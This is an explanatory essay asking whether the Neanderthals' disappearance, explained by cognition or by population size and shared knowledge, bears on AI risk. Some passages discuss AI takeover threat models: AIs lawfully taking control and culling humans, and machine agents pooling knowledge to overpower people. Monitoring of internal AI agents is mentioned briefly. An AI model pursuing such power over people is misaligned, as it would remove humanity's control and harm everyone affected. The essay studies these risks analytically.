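Barnett accepts that his argument against violent takeover does not cover a peaceful one. In the LessWrong discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another reader imagined AIs that got politicians to legalise heat pollution and then built robot factories across the ocean floor until the seas boiled. Barnett said he would count that as violent and unlawful. The reader replied that nobody calls coal companies' pollution violent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that AIs might take control lawfully, decide that humans were using too many resources, and cull them by legitimate means until a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Barnett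 thought a takeover in which AIs beat people "fair and square" would be much better than a violent one, and not very bad in itself.

### Suspecting a confounder and finding one

It is always possible to suggest another cause. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, British American Tobacco told the US Congress, in response to requests made in 2003, that the causes of lung cancer and heart disease were "complex" and that nobody had scientifically established how they worked, but this complexity was not evidence that smoking was harmless.

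Murray and Hernán identified the factors that might explain the survival gap and used measurements from almost 2,800 men to show that the gap shrank when they adjusted for those factors. Nobody can do this for the Neanderthals, because there was only one replacement and no one kept records. There is also no common scale for comparing a difference in minds with a difference in numbers or immunity, so the claim that the cognitive gap was the smaller one is partly a matter of judgement. A small gap makes intelligence a less likely cause, but the true cause is unknown and could still be intelligence.

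A rival cause may also be a consequence of intelligence. If *Homo sapiens* were more numerous partly because they were slightly better at learning, as in the compounding account, it would be a mistake to treat population size as a confounder, because intelligence would have had its effect partly through population size.

Even if Barnett is right that the Neanderthals support only the "sometimes" claim, the risk may still be large enough to worry about. He argues that this claim implies fewer concrete policies than the "by default" claim, but a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction would mean an expected loss of 400 million of the eight billion people now alive. Neither that probability nor any other can be inferred from the Neanderthals, since "sometimes" could mean once in a thousand cases.

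People who agree about the Neanderthals could still disagree about how much AI risk is acceptable. Barnett told Greenblatt that delaying AI until the total risk of catastrophe fell below 0.1% would probably be intolerable. Greenblatt guessed that people who care most about the far future would want to wait until another year's delay would reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, or perhaps only 0.01.

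If the near-equality argument succeeds, it removes one reason for alarm about AI, but it is no evidence that a large gap in intelligence would be safe. Barnett agrees that AI is risky, expects that AIs will eventually be able to "defeat all of us combined", and thinks it highly plausible that their values will differ substantially from ours. He suggests that humanity's best hope of long-term survival may be to merge with AIs, perhaps as the Neanderthals merged with us.

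## The case that population size and shared knowledge decided the outcome

In 2020, specialists scored the possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance and ranked small population size first and cognitive differences nearly last. The shared-knowledge explanation offers one reason population size might have mattered so much, which is that small, scattered groups have few people to learn from, as well as few mates. On this view, a *Homo sapiens* hunter could draw on the discoveries of far more people than a Neanderthal could, and this mattered even if none of those people was cleverer than a Neanderthal.

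Someone who holds this view can agree with Schoenemann that the two species' minds were nearly equal and still think the case is relevant to AI, because machines may be able to share knowledge much better than people can. For the explanation to hold, Neanderthals must have lived in smaller and more isolated groups, such groups must build up less know-how, and the shortfall must have been large enough to matter. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before it.

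### Small bands and isolated lineages

The evidence on band size comes largely from a cave in the Altai Mountains, where geneticists recovered DNA from eleven Neanderthals. Several of them were related, including a father and daughter, so the eleven belonged to one band. People inherit one copy of each gene from each parent, and in these Neanderthals the two copies were often the same, which suggests their parents shared many ancestors. In *Why did we replace the Neanderthals?*, the palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich estimates from this DNA that the average band had about 20 people. Modern hunter-gatherers such as the Hadzabe of Tanzania live in bands of 10 to 60, which belong to looser tribes of a thousand or more.

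Small groups lose genetic variety more easily than large ones. If one person in ten carries a gene for curly hair, a band of ten has a single carrier, and one death can remove the gene. A band of fifty has five carriers. Geneticists therefore infer small populations from low genetic variety, which is how they arrived at estimates of 2,400 or 3,400 effective breeding Neanderthals.

This evidence could be misleading for several reasons. DNA reflects who had children with whom, so a band of 60 that seldom took in outsiders could look much like a band of 20. The Altai was also the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range, thousands of kilometres from where *Homo sapiens* replaced the last of them. And low genetic variety can result from an old population crash. The geneticist Razib Khan (2024), in *All together now*, thinks Neanderthal populations crashed repeatedly, and that each time a single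 surviving population supplied the ancestors of all later Neanderthals. Their descendants would have had little variety for a long time, even if their groups had grown large again. Geneticists can partly distinguish recent inbreeding from an ancient crash, because inbreeding leaves long identical stretches of DNA and a crash leaves short ones.

Evidence of isolation in western Europe comes from Grotte Mandrin, where the archaeologist Ludovic Slimak's team found a Neanderthal they named Thorin, who lived about 45,000 years ago. According to Khan, Thorin's lineage had separated from those of other European Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago, and for more than 50,000 years his people did not interbreed with neighbours a week's walk away. They were not completely isolated, since they show some affinity with Neanderthals from Iberia. Genetic isolation is also only indirect evidence about shared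 knowledge, because groups can exchange techniques without interbreeding.

For *Homo sapiens*, Khan relies on Europeans of about 35,000 years ago. In a passage that the economics site Econlib quotes, he writes that they show hardly any inbreeding and consistently chose unrelated mates, which would have required wide social networks. But they lived some 5,000 years after the Neanderthals had gone. The Ranis people, who lived at the same time as Neanderthals, had an effective population of only about 300. Their disappearance fits the idea that small populations fail. But their small population also means that the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe lacked the advantage in numbers that the explanation gives to the species as a whole, though the later migration may have had it.

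Researchers also disagree about why Neanderthal groups would have been smaller. Longrich suggests that the same land would have fed fewer Neanderthals, because they were heavier, so each one needed more food, and they may have eaten more meat. Khan attributes the difference to temperament. He thinks Neanderthals may have been more inventive, while *Homo sapiens* had a stronger drive to socialise and imitate. He cites Slimak's view that Neanderthal tools show the choices of individual makers, while *Homo sapiens* made standardised blades.

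If Khan is right, *Homo sapiens* had a mental advantage in sociability rather than reasoning, which a comparison of problem-solving ability would miss. Khan reports a third possibility, suggested by the Harvard geneticist David Reich, that a cultural innovation with no genetic change behind it set off the expansion of *Homo sapiens* about 50,000 years ago. Longrich's and Reich's accounts don't require any difference in minds.

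### How know-how depends on numbers

Joseph Henrich attributes human success to "collective brains", the pooled knowledge of people who learn from one another. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which became stranded in the Australian interior around 1860. The explorers lacked skills that any local adolescent had. They could not fish or hunt well enough to survive, and they ate nardoo, an aquatic fern that is toxic unless prepared properly. Local Aboriginal people ground, leached and heated it.

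In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture based on his book, Henrich (2016) used Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's comparison of ten societies in Oceania to show that population size matters. Larger islands had larger populations and more kinds of fishing and foraging tools, and their tools were more complex. The correlations were strong (standardised coefficients of about 0.7 and 0.8) and held after controlling for environmental differences, though ten societies is a small sample.

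Henrich thinks Tasmania is one of the isolated societies that lost skills in this way. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia, and over the next 10,000 years its people lost, or never developed, bone tools, nets, fishing spears and clothing for cold weather. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania had about 4,000 people with a toolkit of around 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait in Victoria had nearly all of those items and hundreds more. Henrich considers innate differences an unlikely explanation, since the main difference was that Victorians remained connected to the rest of the continent.

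The Tasmanians nevertheless survived in isolation for all that time, even though their know-how was shrinking. They had no better-equipped rival, so the explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction also needs the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tested the effect in two laboratory experiments of 100 people each. Participants reproduced an image in complicated editing software, then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next "generation". They were paid for their students' results as well as their own. Each new participant could learn from either one predecessor or five. By the tenth generation, everyone who had learned from five people was more skilled than everyone who had learned from one. In the second experiment, which began with experts, groups with five teachers lost skill more slowly and settled at a higher level than groups with one.

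This is good evidence that access to more teachers can raise skill without any difference in ability. It is harder to know how much this helped ice-age hunters. Longrich points out that the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of people. A band of 20 contains 190 possible pairs, and a band of 30 contains 435. But nobody knows how many useful techniques a Neanderthal band lost because it had fewer pairs.

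### The Geniuses and the Butterflies

Henrich's book contains a thought experiment that separates cleverness from connection. *Book Review*, an essay on the book, quotes it in full. Imagine two very large prehuman populations:

- The Geniuses each have a one-in-ten chance of devising a certain invention in a lifetime, but each has only one friend to learn from.
- The Butterflies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, but each has ten friends.

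Henrich's Geniuses are 100 times more inventive than his Butterflies, while the Butterflies are only ten times more social. In both populations, someone whose friend has the invention learns it from that friend half the time. Henrich calculates that about 18% of Geniuses end up with the invention, compared with 99.9% of Butterflies.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance of inventing the thing alone, *n* the number of friends, and *q* the share of the population that has it once that share has stopped changing. Each friend has the invention with probability *q* and passes it on half the time, so the chance of learning nothing from one friend is 1 − *q*/2, and from all of them (1 − *q*/2)ⁿ. Someone ends up without the invention only if they neither devise it nor learn it, which gives

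1 − *q* = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*/2)ⁿ.

For the Geniuses, *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 1, so *q* = 0.1 + 0.45*q*, and *q* is 0.1/0.55, or 18%. A little over half of those people invented it themselves. For the Butterflies, almost every friend already has the invention, so the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand, and 99.9% of them end up with it.

The same formula gives the result for other numbers of friends:

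| Friends to learn from | Share of Geniuses with the invention | Share of Butterflies with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The Butterflies' share jumps between two friends and three because an invention can then spread like an infection. With three friends each, a person who has it passes it on to 1.5 others on average, so it spreads by itself. With one friend each, the average is only 0.5, and the invention dies out unless people keep reinventing it. Inventiveness therefore goes from mattering a great deal to hardly mattering as people become better connected.

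The thought experiment is weaker as an account of real populations. It follows a single invention, whereas a population that was 100 times more inventive would have many more inventions to pass on. It also assumes that both populations are very large. In an isolated band of 20 Butterflies, someone would devise the invention about once in 50 lifetimes, and the band might well die out before then or forget the invention afterwards. The numbers are invented too, so the model shows that a less inventive population could end up better equipped, but not that *Homo sapiens* did. Real discoveries do seem to depend heavily on the network, though. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) point out that several people independently arrived at discoveries and inventions such as calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that their elements were already in circulation.

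### Machines as a well-connected population

AI systems could have the Butterflies' advantage in an extreme form, since each copy starts with everything the original knew, and the copies can read each other's notes as fast as they can process text. If Homo sapiens prevailed because of shared knowledge, machines would not need to be individually smarter than people to have the same kind of advantage over us. Evidence that the cognitive gap was small would then not be reassuring, because the danger would come from the number of machines and how they pool what they learn.

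Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, already had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These agents do research and engineering, including work on the next models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that they made more than a billion decisions that month, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Claude did most of the task under human supervision in 26% of the company's AI research and development, and worked fully autonomously in none of it.

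Suppose each of 30,000 agents were as uninventive as a Butterfly, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making some discovery in a given period. About 30 of them would make it, and all 30,000 could have it soon afterwards. This calculation overstates the agents' advantage because it treats them as independent. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so 30,000 of them would discover less than 30,000 different minds. Agents also don't automatically know what others have found. Someone has to set up a place where they record their findings, or train the findings into a later model.

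Anthropic tried sharing knowledge among AIs on a small scale. It gave nine Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research and a forum for posting their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of a performance gap after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours to close about four times as much of the gap. The agents may therefore have done better because there were more of them, without being better than the humans hour for hour. The comparison does not isolate the value of sharing, because no group of nine agents worked without a forum.

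### The sceptics' use of the same point

The idea that knowledge matters more than individual brains can also be a reason to worry less about AI. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made that case in its 2022 *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She writes that human-level intelligence by itself gets you "nearly nothing", and compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from what other people discovered and from banks, trade and the internet, which let him coordinate with them.

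So we should not expect a machine as clever as a person, or twice as clever, to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might contribute a great deal to one research project, but Grace does not expect it to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people can.

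A machine would have to get its power from society, as people do, and society might not cooperate. People gain from the common stock of knowledge because they have jobs, money and legal rights, and humans can decide which of these to give to machines. Grace expects AIs' work to be sold into the economy, with the proceeds going to the AIs' owners and the benefits shared among people. She sees no more reason for an AI to build a private stock of knowledge than for a household to do so.

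Grace does not think this settles the matter. Some know-how exists only in habits, workplaces and machinery, but her best guess is that AIs will "easily do better than humans" at using the rest and at coordinating with each other. In that case they might be in a stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. Her argument about the Manhattan Project also applies to one machine or a few. She allows that a large set of AIs, together more capable than many people, could make great progress, and 30,000 agents are much closer to that than von Neumann was.

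In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that human power comes from technology more than from intelligence, and that people can use AI to increase their own power too. Grace gives the example of an AI that makes art, which would be much faster than a human artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 with an AI art program. The right comparison for an advanced AI is therefore a person with the best available tools.

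That would protect people only if they could keep up with the tools. Grace notes that a separate machine might have the advantage in quick exchanges, where a person has no time to consult anything, and that some abilities might not be available as tools. The Neanderthal case is also discouraging, because Neanderthals could in principle have copied useful techniques from *Homo sapiens* and they disappeared anyway. Perhaps they met the newcomers too rarely to learn much. If so, access to the knowledge mattered most, and people today have plenty of access.

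How long they keep it depends partly on the companies that build AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It concluded that the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, much as Grace would expect. But the company had not released the models responsible. So some AI capability is held privately, but by humans. Humans would be in a position like the Neanderthals' only if machines came to control that capability.

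### Better minds against more of them

Yudkowsky (2013), who is on the worried side, doubts that numbers are so powerful. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that human groups make poor use of their combined brainpower. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against "the World", a team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimates that the team had about 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, which weakens the example substantially.

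He also thinks science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. Vastly more scientists worked between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he judges that progress was no faster. He admits that this is an impression, and that it covers many fields outside his own. If the cause is that discoveries must come in sequence, extra machines would not help much either. He leans towards explanations specific to humans, such as bureaucracy, slow speech and the need to educate every scientist from scratch.

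Yudkowsky remarks that if the World team had had the likely advantages of AIs, its members could have copied chess skill from one to another and scaled more efficiently. This implies that numbers still matter, but that eight billion people would be a weaker defence against AIs with those advantages than they might seem.

The economist Robin Hanson puts more weight on the number of minds. Yudkowsky describes a 1998 paper in which Hanson modelled an economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains that do skilled work and can be copied as fast as people can build computers. The ems are no cleverer than existing humans, yet the economy doubles within months. On the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, which Hanson had not confirmed, no single AI would matter much compared with the world economy. Growth would speed up gradually as machines did more of the economy's thinking, and people would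 have some chance to react. Yudkowsky expects a more sudden change, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, which no human society has been able to do.

Chess and Henrich's thought experiment favour opposite sides because they involve different kinds of problem. Every position in a chess game is new, so a good move does little to help with the next one, and the smarter player has the advantage. A way to make a warm coat stays useful for generations, so the advantage goes to whoever spreads and remembers it best. Hunting and toolmaking are mostly problems of this second kind, which favours the shared-knowledge explanation of what happened to the Neanderthals.

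The size of the difference in minds matters too. In its extreme form, the case for quality holds that no number of chimpanzees would add up to one human. This is plausible because a chimpanzee cannot learn some things however many teachers it has. Nothing suggests such a barrier between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, so numbers and connections had much more room to decide the outcome. They would have similar room between people and a population of machines at roughly human level. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson habitually tests claims about AI by asking why humans don't have the supposed advantage themselves. Copying passes that test easily, since people cannot copy a trained scientist.

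## How large the cognitive gap was

The most precise estimate puts the cognitive gap at no more than 0.14 standard deviations. It comes from a 2026 study of brain anatomy that re-examined the findings of a 2018 study. Genes and archaeological finds also provide evidence about the gap, but nobody can turn that evidence into a number.

### Fitting a modern brain into a fossil skull

No Neanderthal brain has survived, but the inside of a skull preserves the outline of the brain, and researchers can make a cast of that space, called an endocast. Neanderthal endocasts differ in shape from those of modern humans and are slightly larger on average. For a long time, researchers took the difference in shape as a sign of weaker language, planning or memory.

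In *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) estimated the shape of the brains that four Neanderthal and four early *Homo sapiens* skulls once held. They took CT scans of the skulls, filled in the missing parts by computer and made a digital endocast of each. They then averaged MRI scans of 1,185 living people into one standard brain with its own endocast. For each fossil, they calculated how the standard endocast would have to deform to match the fossil's, and deformed the standard brain in the same way. This technique, deformation mapping, produces an estimated brain with every region labelled, so the team could measure each region.

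Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the groups. Ogihara told Scientific American's *Human Brain Gain* that the team had expected a difference in the frontal lobes, which researchers associate with higher thought, but found none. The clearest difference was in the cerebellum, which sits at the lower back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and plays a part in language and memory. The Neanderthal cerebellum was smaller relative to the cerebrum, the much larger part of the brain above it. The average ratio was 0.127 in Neanderthals, 0.135 in early *Homo sapiens* and 0.136 in living people.

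The team published the volumes for each skull, in cubic centimetres (cc), and dividing one by the other gives the individual ratios:

| Skull | Age in years | Cerebellum (cc) | Cerebrum (cc) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 (Neanderthal) | 50,000–70,000 | 182 | 1,304 | 0.140 |
| La Ferrassie 1 (Neanderthal) | 43,000–45,000 | 166 | 1,268 | 0.131 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 (Neanderthal) | 47,000–56,000 | 140 | 1,159 | 0.121 |
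| Forbes' Quarry 1 (Neanderthal) | unknown | 106 | 912 | 0.116 |
| Skhul 5 (*Homo sapiens*) | 100,000–135,000 | 146 | 1,053 | 0.139 |
| Qafzeh 9 (*Homo sapiens*) | 90,000–120,000 | 147 | 1,075 | 0.137 |
| Mladeč 1 (*Homo sapiens*) | about 35,000 | 165 | 1,205 | 0.137 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 (*Homo sapiens*) | about 32,000 | 156 | 1,208 | 0.129 |

The highest of the eight ratios belongs to a Neanderthal, Amud 1, and the lowest to another, Forbes' Quarry 1. Without Forbes' Quarry 1, the average difference between the species would shrink from 0.008 to 0.005. The four Neanderthal ratios are also not fully independent. The team used Forbes' Quarry 1 to rebuild the damaged base of the La Chapelle skull, then used La Chapelle to complete the other three. The cerebellum sits just above the base of the skull, so one fossil's reconstructed cerebellum may partly reflect the shape of another.

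The difference was statistically significant in the team's test because they estimated normal variation almost entirely from the 1,185 living people. The four Neanderthals vary about twice as much as living people do. A t-test on the eight fossils alone gives a t-value of about 1.5, and significance in a sample that small normally requires about 2.5. The result held up when Kochiyama and colleagues simulated thousands of extra fossil brains, but they assumed that the extinct groups varied as much as living people.

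The Neanderthal cerebellum was small only relative to a large cerebrum. It averaged 149 cc, the same as in living people, while early *Homo sapiens* averaged 153 cc. Kochiyama and colleagues argue that a bigger cerebellum can process more because it consists of many copies of the same simple circuit. But if capacity depends on the number of circuits, Neanderthals had about as much as we do.

To link the cerebellum to ability, the team used brain scans and psychological test results from 1,095 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, an American study. People whose cerebellum was large for their head size scored slightly higher on attention and inhibition, mental flexibility, speech, working memory and memory for events, but not on processing speed. The strongest correlation, with attention and inhibition, was about 0.13, so cerebellum size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in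 scores.

The right half of the Neanderthal cerebellum also looked smaller than the left. This could matter for language, because the right half connects to the left side of the cerebrum. Kochiyama and colleagues caution that pressure in the ground may have distorted the fossils, and say the finding should be checked against more skulls.

Emiliano Bruner, who studies fossil brains and was not part of the team, raised a deeper problem in *Human Brain Gain*. Deforming a modern brain to fit a Neanderthal skull always produces a deformed modern brain, so the method cannot show changes that arose in only one of the lineages after they split. The team defended the method by pointing out that it could turn chimpanzee brains into good approximations of bonobo brains, although those two species separated earlier than Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* did. That is reasonable evidence that the method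 gets the brain's outer shape roughly right, with an average error of about 2 millimetres. It is weaker evidence about the brain's internal structure, and it came from only eight chimpanzees and three bonobos.

### Comparing the gap with living people

Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, asked how unusual differences of this kind are. They applied deformation mapping to MRI scans of living Americans of European ancestry and living Han Chinese people. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* gives 100 people in each group, while Particle.news' *New Research Undercuts ‘Smarter Humans’ Theory for Neanderthal Disappearance* gives about 200.

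The team compared the groups in the same 13 regions as the 2018 study. In nine of them, the Americans and the Chinese differed more from each other than Neanderthals had from early *Homo sapiens*. When the team used a finer division into 116 regions, 43% differed significantly between the two living groups, according to Infobae's *¿Los neandertales eran igual de ingeniosos que los humanos modernos?* (2026).

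Differences like these were not surprising. *Comparison of the brain development trajectory between Chinese and U.S. children* describes an older study in which the average brain of 56 Chinese men was about 5% shorter, 6% wider and 11% lower than a standard brain based on 152 North Americans. Hardly any researchers think such differences make one living population more capable than another.

In a passage ScienceAlert quotes at length, Schoenemann and colleagues argue from this that anyone who considers the Neanderthal differences important for thought and evolution must say the same of the differences between living populations. Since nearly everyone rejects that view of living populations, the researchers argue, they should reject it for Neanderthals too.

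The argument works well against people who infer a weaker mind from the shape of a Neanderthal endocast. It is less effective against the 2018 study, which relied mainly on the cerebellum and not on a count of all 13 regions, because nine larger differences elsewhere do not cancel a difference there. The team's other result, that the anatomical differences predict a cognitive gap of 0.14 SD or less, does answer that study.

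In the 2018 data, a large difference in anatomy roughly predicts a slight difference in ability. The average ratios of the two species differ by 0.008, or about 1.6 SD, since the SD among living people is 0.005. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.13 gives a predicted gap of about 0.2 SD in attention and inhibition. The same calculation gives 0.14 to 0.16 SD for the other abilities linked to the cerebellum. The ratio is a crude measure, so these figures need not match those of Schoenemann's team, but they are in the same range.

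### What 0.14 standard deviations means

On an IQ scale, 0.14 SD is about 2 points. A randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the lower-scoring group about 54% of the time. The two bell curves would overlap by about 94%, so a test score would barely help anyone guess a person's species.

The difference is more visible among the most able. With 10,000 people in each group, about 21 in the higher group and 14 in the lower would have an IQ above 145, which is 3 SD above the lower group's average. If rare, exceptionally able people made most of the useful discoveries, an average gap of 2 points could therefore matter more than it sounds, but only if the discoveries spread to other people.

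These conversions depend on several assumptions:

- Ability can be placed on a single scale, and it follows a bell curve in both species.
- Both species have the same spread of ability. This matters a great deal for the extremes. If the spread were 10% wider in *Homo sapiens*, they would have about 3.5 times as many people above the cut-off, not 1.6. If it were 10% wider in Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* would have only about two-thirds as many.
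- The weak link between brain anatomy and test scores among living people also holds between the two species.
- The brain regions that the researchers estimated capture the differences that matter.

The last two are hard to defend. Even among living people, cerebellum size accounts for under 2% of the variation in scores, so it is unlikely to capture every cognitive difference between two species. Endocasts don't show how densely neurons fill a region, how they connect or how a child's brain develops. The real gap could be several times 0.14 SD, zero, or in the Neanderthals' favour. Neanderthal brains were slightly larger on average, and larger brains go with slightly higher scores in living people, so a calculation based on total volume would put Neanderthals ahead.

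So 0.14 SD is an upper limit only on the gap that the measured anatomy predicts, and the actual gap could be larger. Schoenemann told Scientific American that deformation mapping is far from perfect but "possibly the best we'll get" unless someone finds a preserved Neanderthal brain. His team compared only two living populations and points out that others may differ by more, which would make the Neanderthal differences look even more ordinary.

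### Ogihara's reply

Ogihara answers that even a tiny average difference can matter over many generations. This is consistent with what he said in 2018, that the difference could be subtle and still matter to natural selection.

Schoenemann's team grants that small differences can have large evolutionary consequences, according to Live Science. But it objects that the Neanderthals disappeared soon after *Homo sapiens* arrived, so it isn't clear that such a small difference had time to contribute. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly a slight advantage changes the sizes of two populations, which brain scans cannot settle.

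Ogihara described the difference to Scientific American as one in "cognitive or behavioral tendencies", which covers more than test scores and could include the sociability that Khan credits to *Homo sapiens*.

The 2026 paper goes further than its data on why Neanderthals disappeared. It states that the evidence "strongly points to demography and genetic swamping", perhaps because of cultural differences. Scans of living Americans and Chinese can make one rival explanation less likely, but they cannot show that Neanderthals were swamped. The case for swamping depends on population sizes and on ancient DNA, in which signs of mixing are oddly one-sided.

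### Genes that differ and genes that don't

Ancient DNA should avoid some of the limits of skull evidence, because geneticists can identify exactly where Neanderthal DNA differed from that of living people and test what those differences do. Two genes have attracted particular attention.

The first, TKTL1, is active in the developing brain. In nearly everyone alive, the protein it makes differs from the Neanderthal version by one building block. Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, added each version to the brains of mouse embryos. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, stem cells that produce many of the neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but the Neanderthal version did not. Lab-grown human brain tissue given the Neanderthal version produced fewer of these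 cells. The team concluded that *Homo sapiens* probably grew more neurons in the frontal lobe than Neanderthals did.

An endocast could miss this sort of difference, since a frontal lobe of the same volume might contain more neurons. But in a rebuttal, also in *Science*, Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) showed that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version, and disputed that it could explain a difference between the two species' brains. Pinson's team replied that it had known about these rare carriers, and that the effect on stem cells was real whether or not it changed their brains.

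Both sides may be right. The laboratory result shows how the change affects cells, but studying people who carry the old version is the best available test of how it affects a person. If they turn out to have ordinary brains and abilities, the change cannot account for much of a gap by itself.

The second gene, NOVA1, makes a protein that helps nerve cells process the instructions they copy from DNA. Again, one building block of the protein differs between Neanderthals and almost everyone alive. For *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal patterns*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave mice the modern human version. These mice made different calls from ordinary mice, both as pups separated from their mothers and as adult males courting females. The experiment suggests that the change affected how *Homo sapiens* used their voices. It does not show that Neanderthals could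 not speak, because mouse calls are very different from language.

Other evidence points to a shared capacity for language. In April 2026 a group led by Jacob Michaelson, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Iowa, reported that modern humans and Neanderthals share the genetic innovations for complex language. The group used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and divided the variants by when they evolved (Vessel, 2026, *Modern humans share genomic innovations for complex language with ancient Neanderthals*). This is compatible with the NOVA1 result, because the two lineages could have inherited most of what language requires from a common ancestor, and *Homo sapiens* could have later acquired a change to the voice.

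Researchers have also studied living people who inherited Neanderthal DNA. *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* (2017) reports that people with more of it had deeper folding in one small area towards the back of the brain. Another group linked Neanderthal fragments to altered activity of two genes involved in brain development, in tissue from the cerebellum and another deep structure. The group warns in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018) that there is no reason to expect a simple link between the brain's overall shape and behaviour.

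A more recent finding shows that a single variant can be misleading. *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that about 20% of people with European ancestry carry at least one copy of a Neanderthal variant associated with a smaller occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that processes vision. Yet Neanderthals had larger occipital lobes than *Homo sapiens*, as National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026) points out. A gene acts together with thousands of others, so its effect in a modern brain may be nothing like its effect in a Neanderthal one. The same caution applies to experiments that put a Neanderthal version of TKTL1 into modern tissue or a human version of NOVA1 into a mouse.

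### What Neanderthals did

Archaeology is the most direct evidence of how Neanderthals behaved. Paola Villa of the University of Colorado and Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University published the best-known review of it in 2014. They examined nearly a dozen explanations of the extinction that assume Neanderthals were inferior, for example because they had worse weapons, a narrower diet or no symbols, and rejected all of them. Snider's *Neanderthals were not inferior to modern humans* describes some of their evidence.

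Neanderthals probably drove hundreds of bison to their deaths in a sinkhole in south-western France. Excavators found the remains of 18 mammoths and five woolly rhinoceroses at the foot of a ravine in the Channel Islands. Hunting like this takes planning and cooperation. Traces on teeth and at cooking sites suggest that Neanderthals also ate peas, acorns, pistachios and wild olives. They left ornaments and used ochre, a mineral pigment, possibly as body paint.

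Villa and Roebroeks traced the old view partly to an unfair comparison. Researchers had compared Neanderthals, who lived in the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of stone toolmaking that ended about 40,000 years ago, with the *Homo sapiens* of the Upper Palaeolithic that followed, when technology was changing quickly. The right comparison is with the *Homo sapiens* who lived at the same time as Neanderthals on other continents. Villa likened the mistake to comparing a Model T Ford with a modern Ferrari and concluding that Henry Ford was less intelligent than Enzo Ferrari. The 2018 brain study has a milder version of this problem, because none of its four *Homo sapiens* skulls belonged to the people who replaced the Neanderthals. Two are at least 90,000 years old, and the other two are from after the Neanderthals had gone.

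Later discoveries have mostly strengthened the case that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were cognitive equals. ScienceAlert lists signs that Neanderthals made fire with tools, produced glue and antibacterial medicines, dived for shells, tailored clothes and created abstract art, often well before *Homo sapiens* did. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* adds a "fat factory" where Neanderthals extracted grease from animal bones.

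Other specialists think the field has moved too far toward treating the two species as cognitive equals. Thomas Wynn, Karenleigh Overmann and Frederick Coolidge replied to claims like Villa and Roebroeks's in a 2016 paper, *The false dichotomy*. They argue that Neanderthals need not have been either stupid or mentally indistinguishable from us. The two species could have differed in ways that mattered to natural selection without either being inferior. In their view, people who claim parity play down archaeological evidence that the two species differed in how often and how elaborately they did certain things.

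One such difference is in art. The oldest known picture of recognisable figures, in a cave on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, is at least 51,200 years old, and researchers credit it to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were still alive then, so the comparison is fair by Villa's standard, and nobody has found an undisputed Neanderthal picture of an animal or a person. But most *Homo sapiens* groups of that time left no such pictures either, and few paintings that old would have survived.

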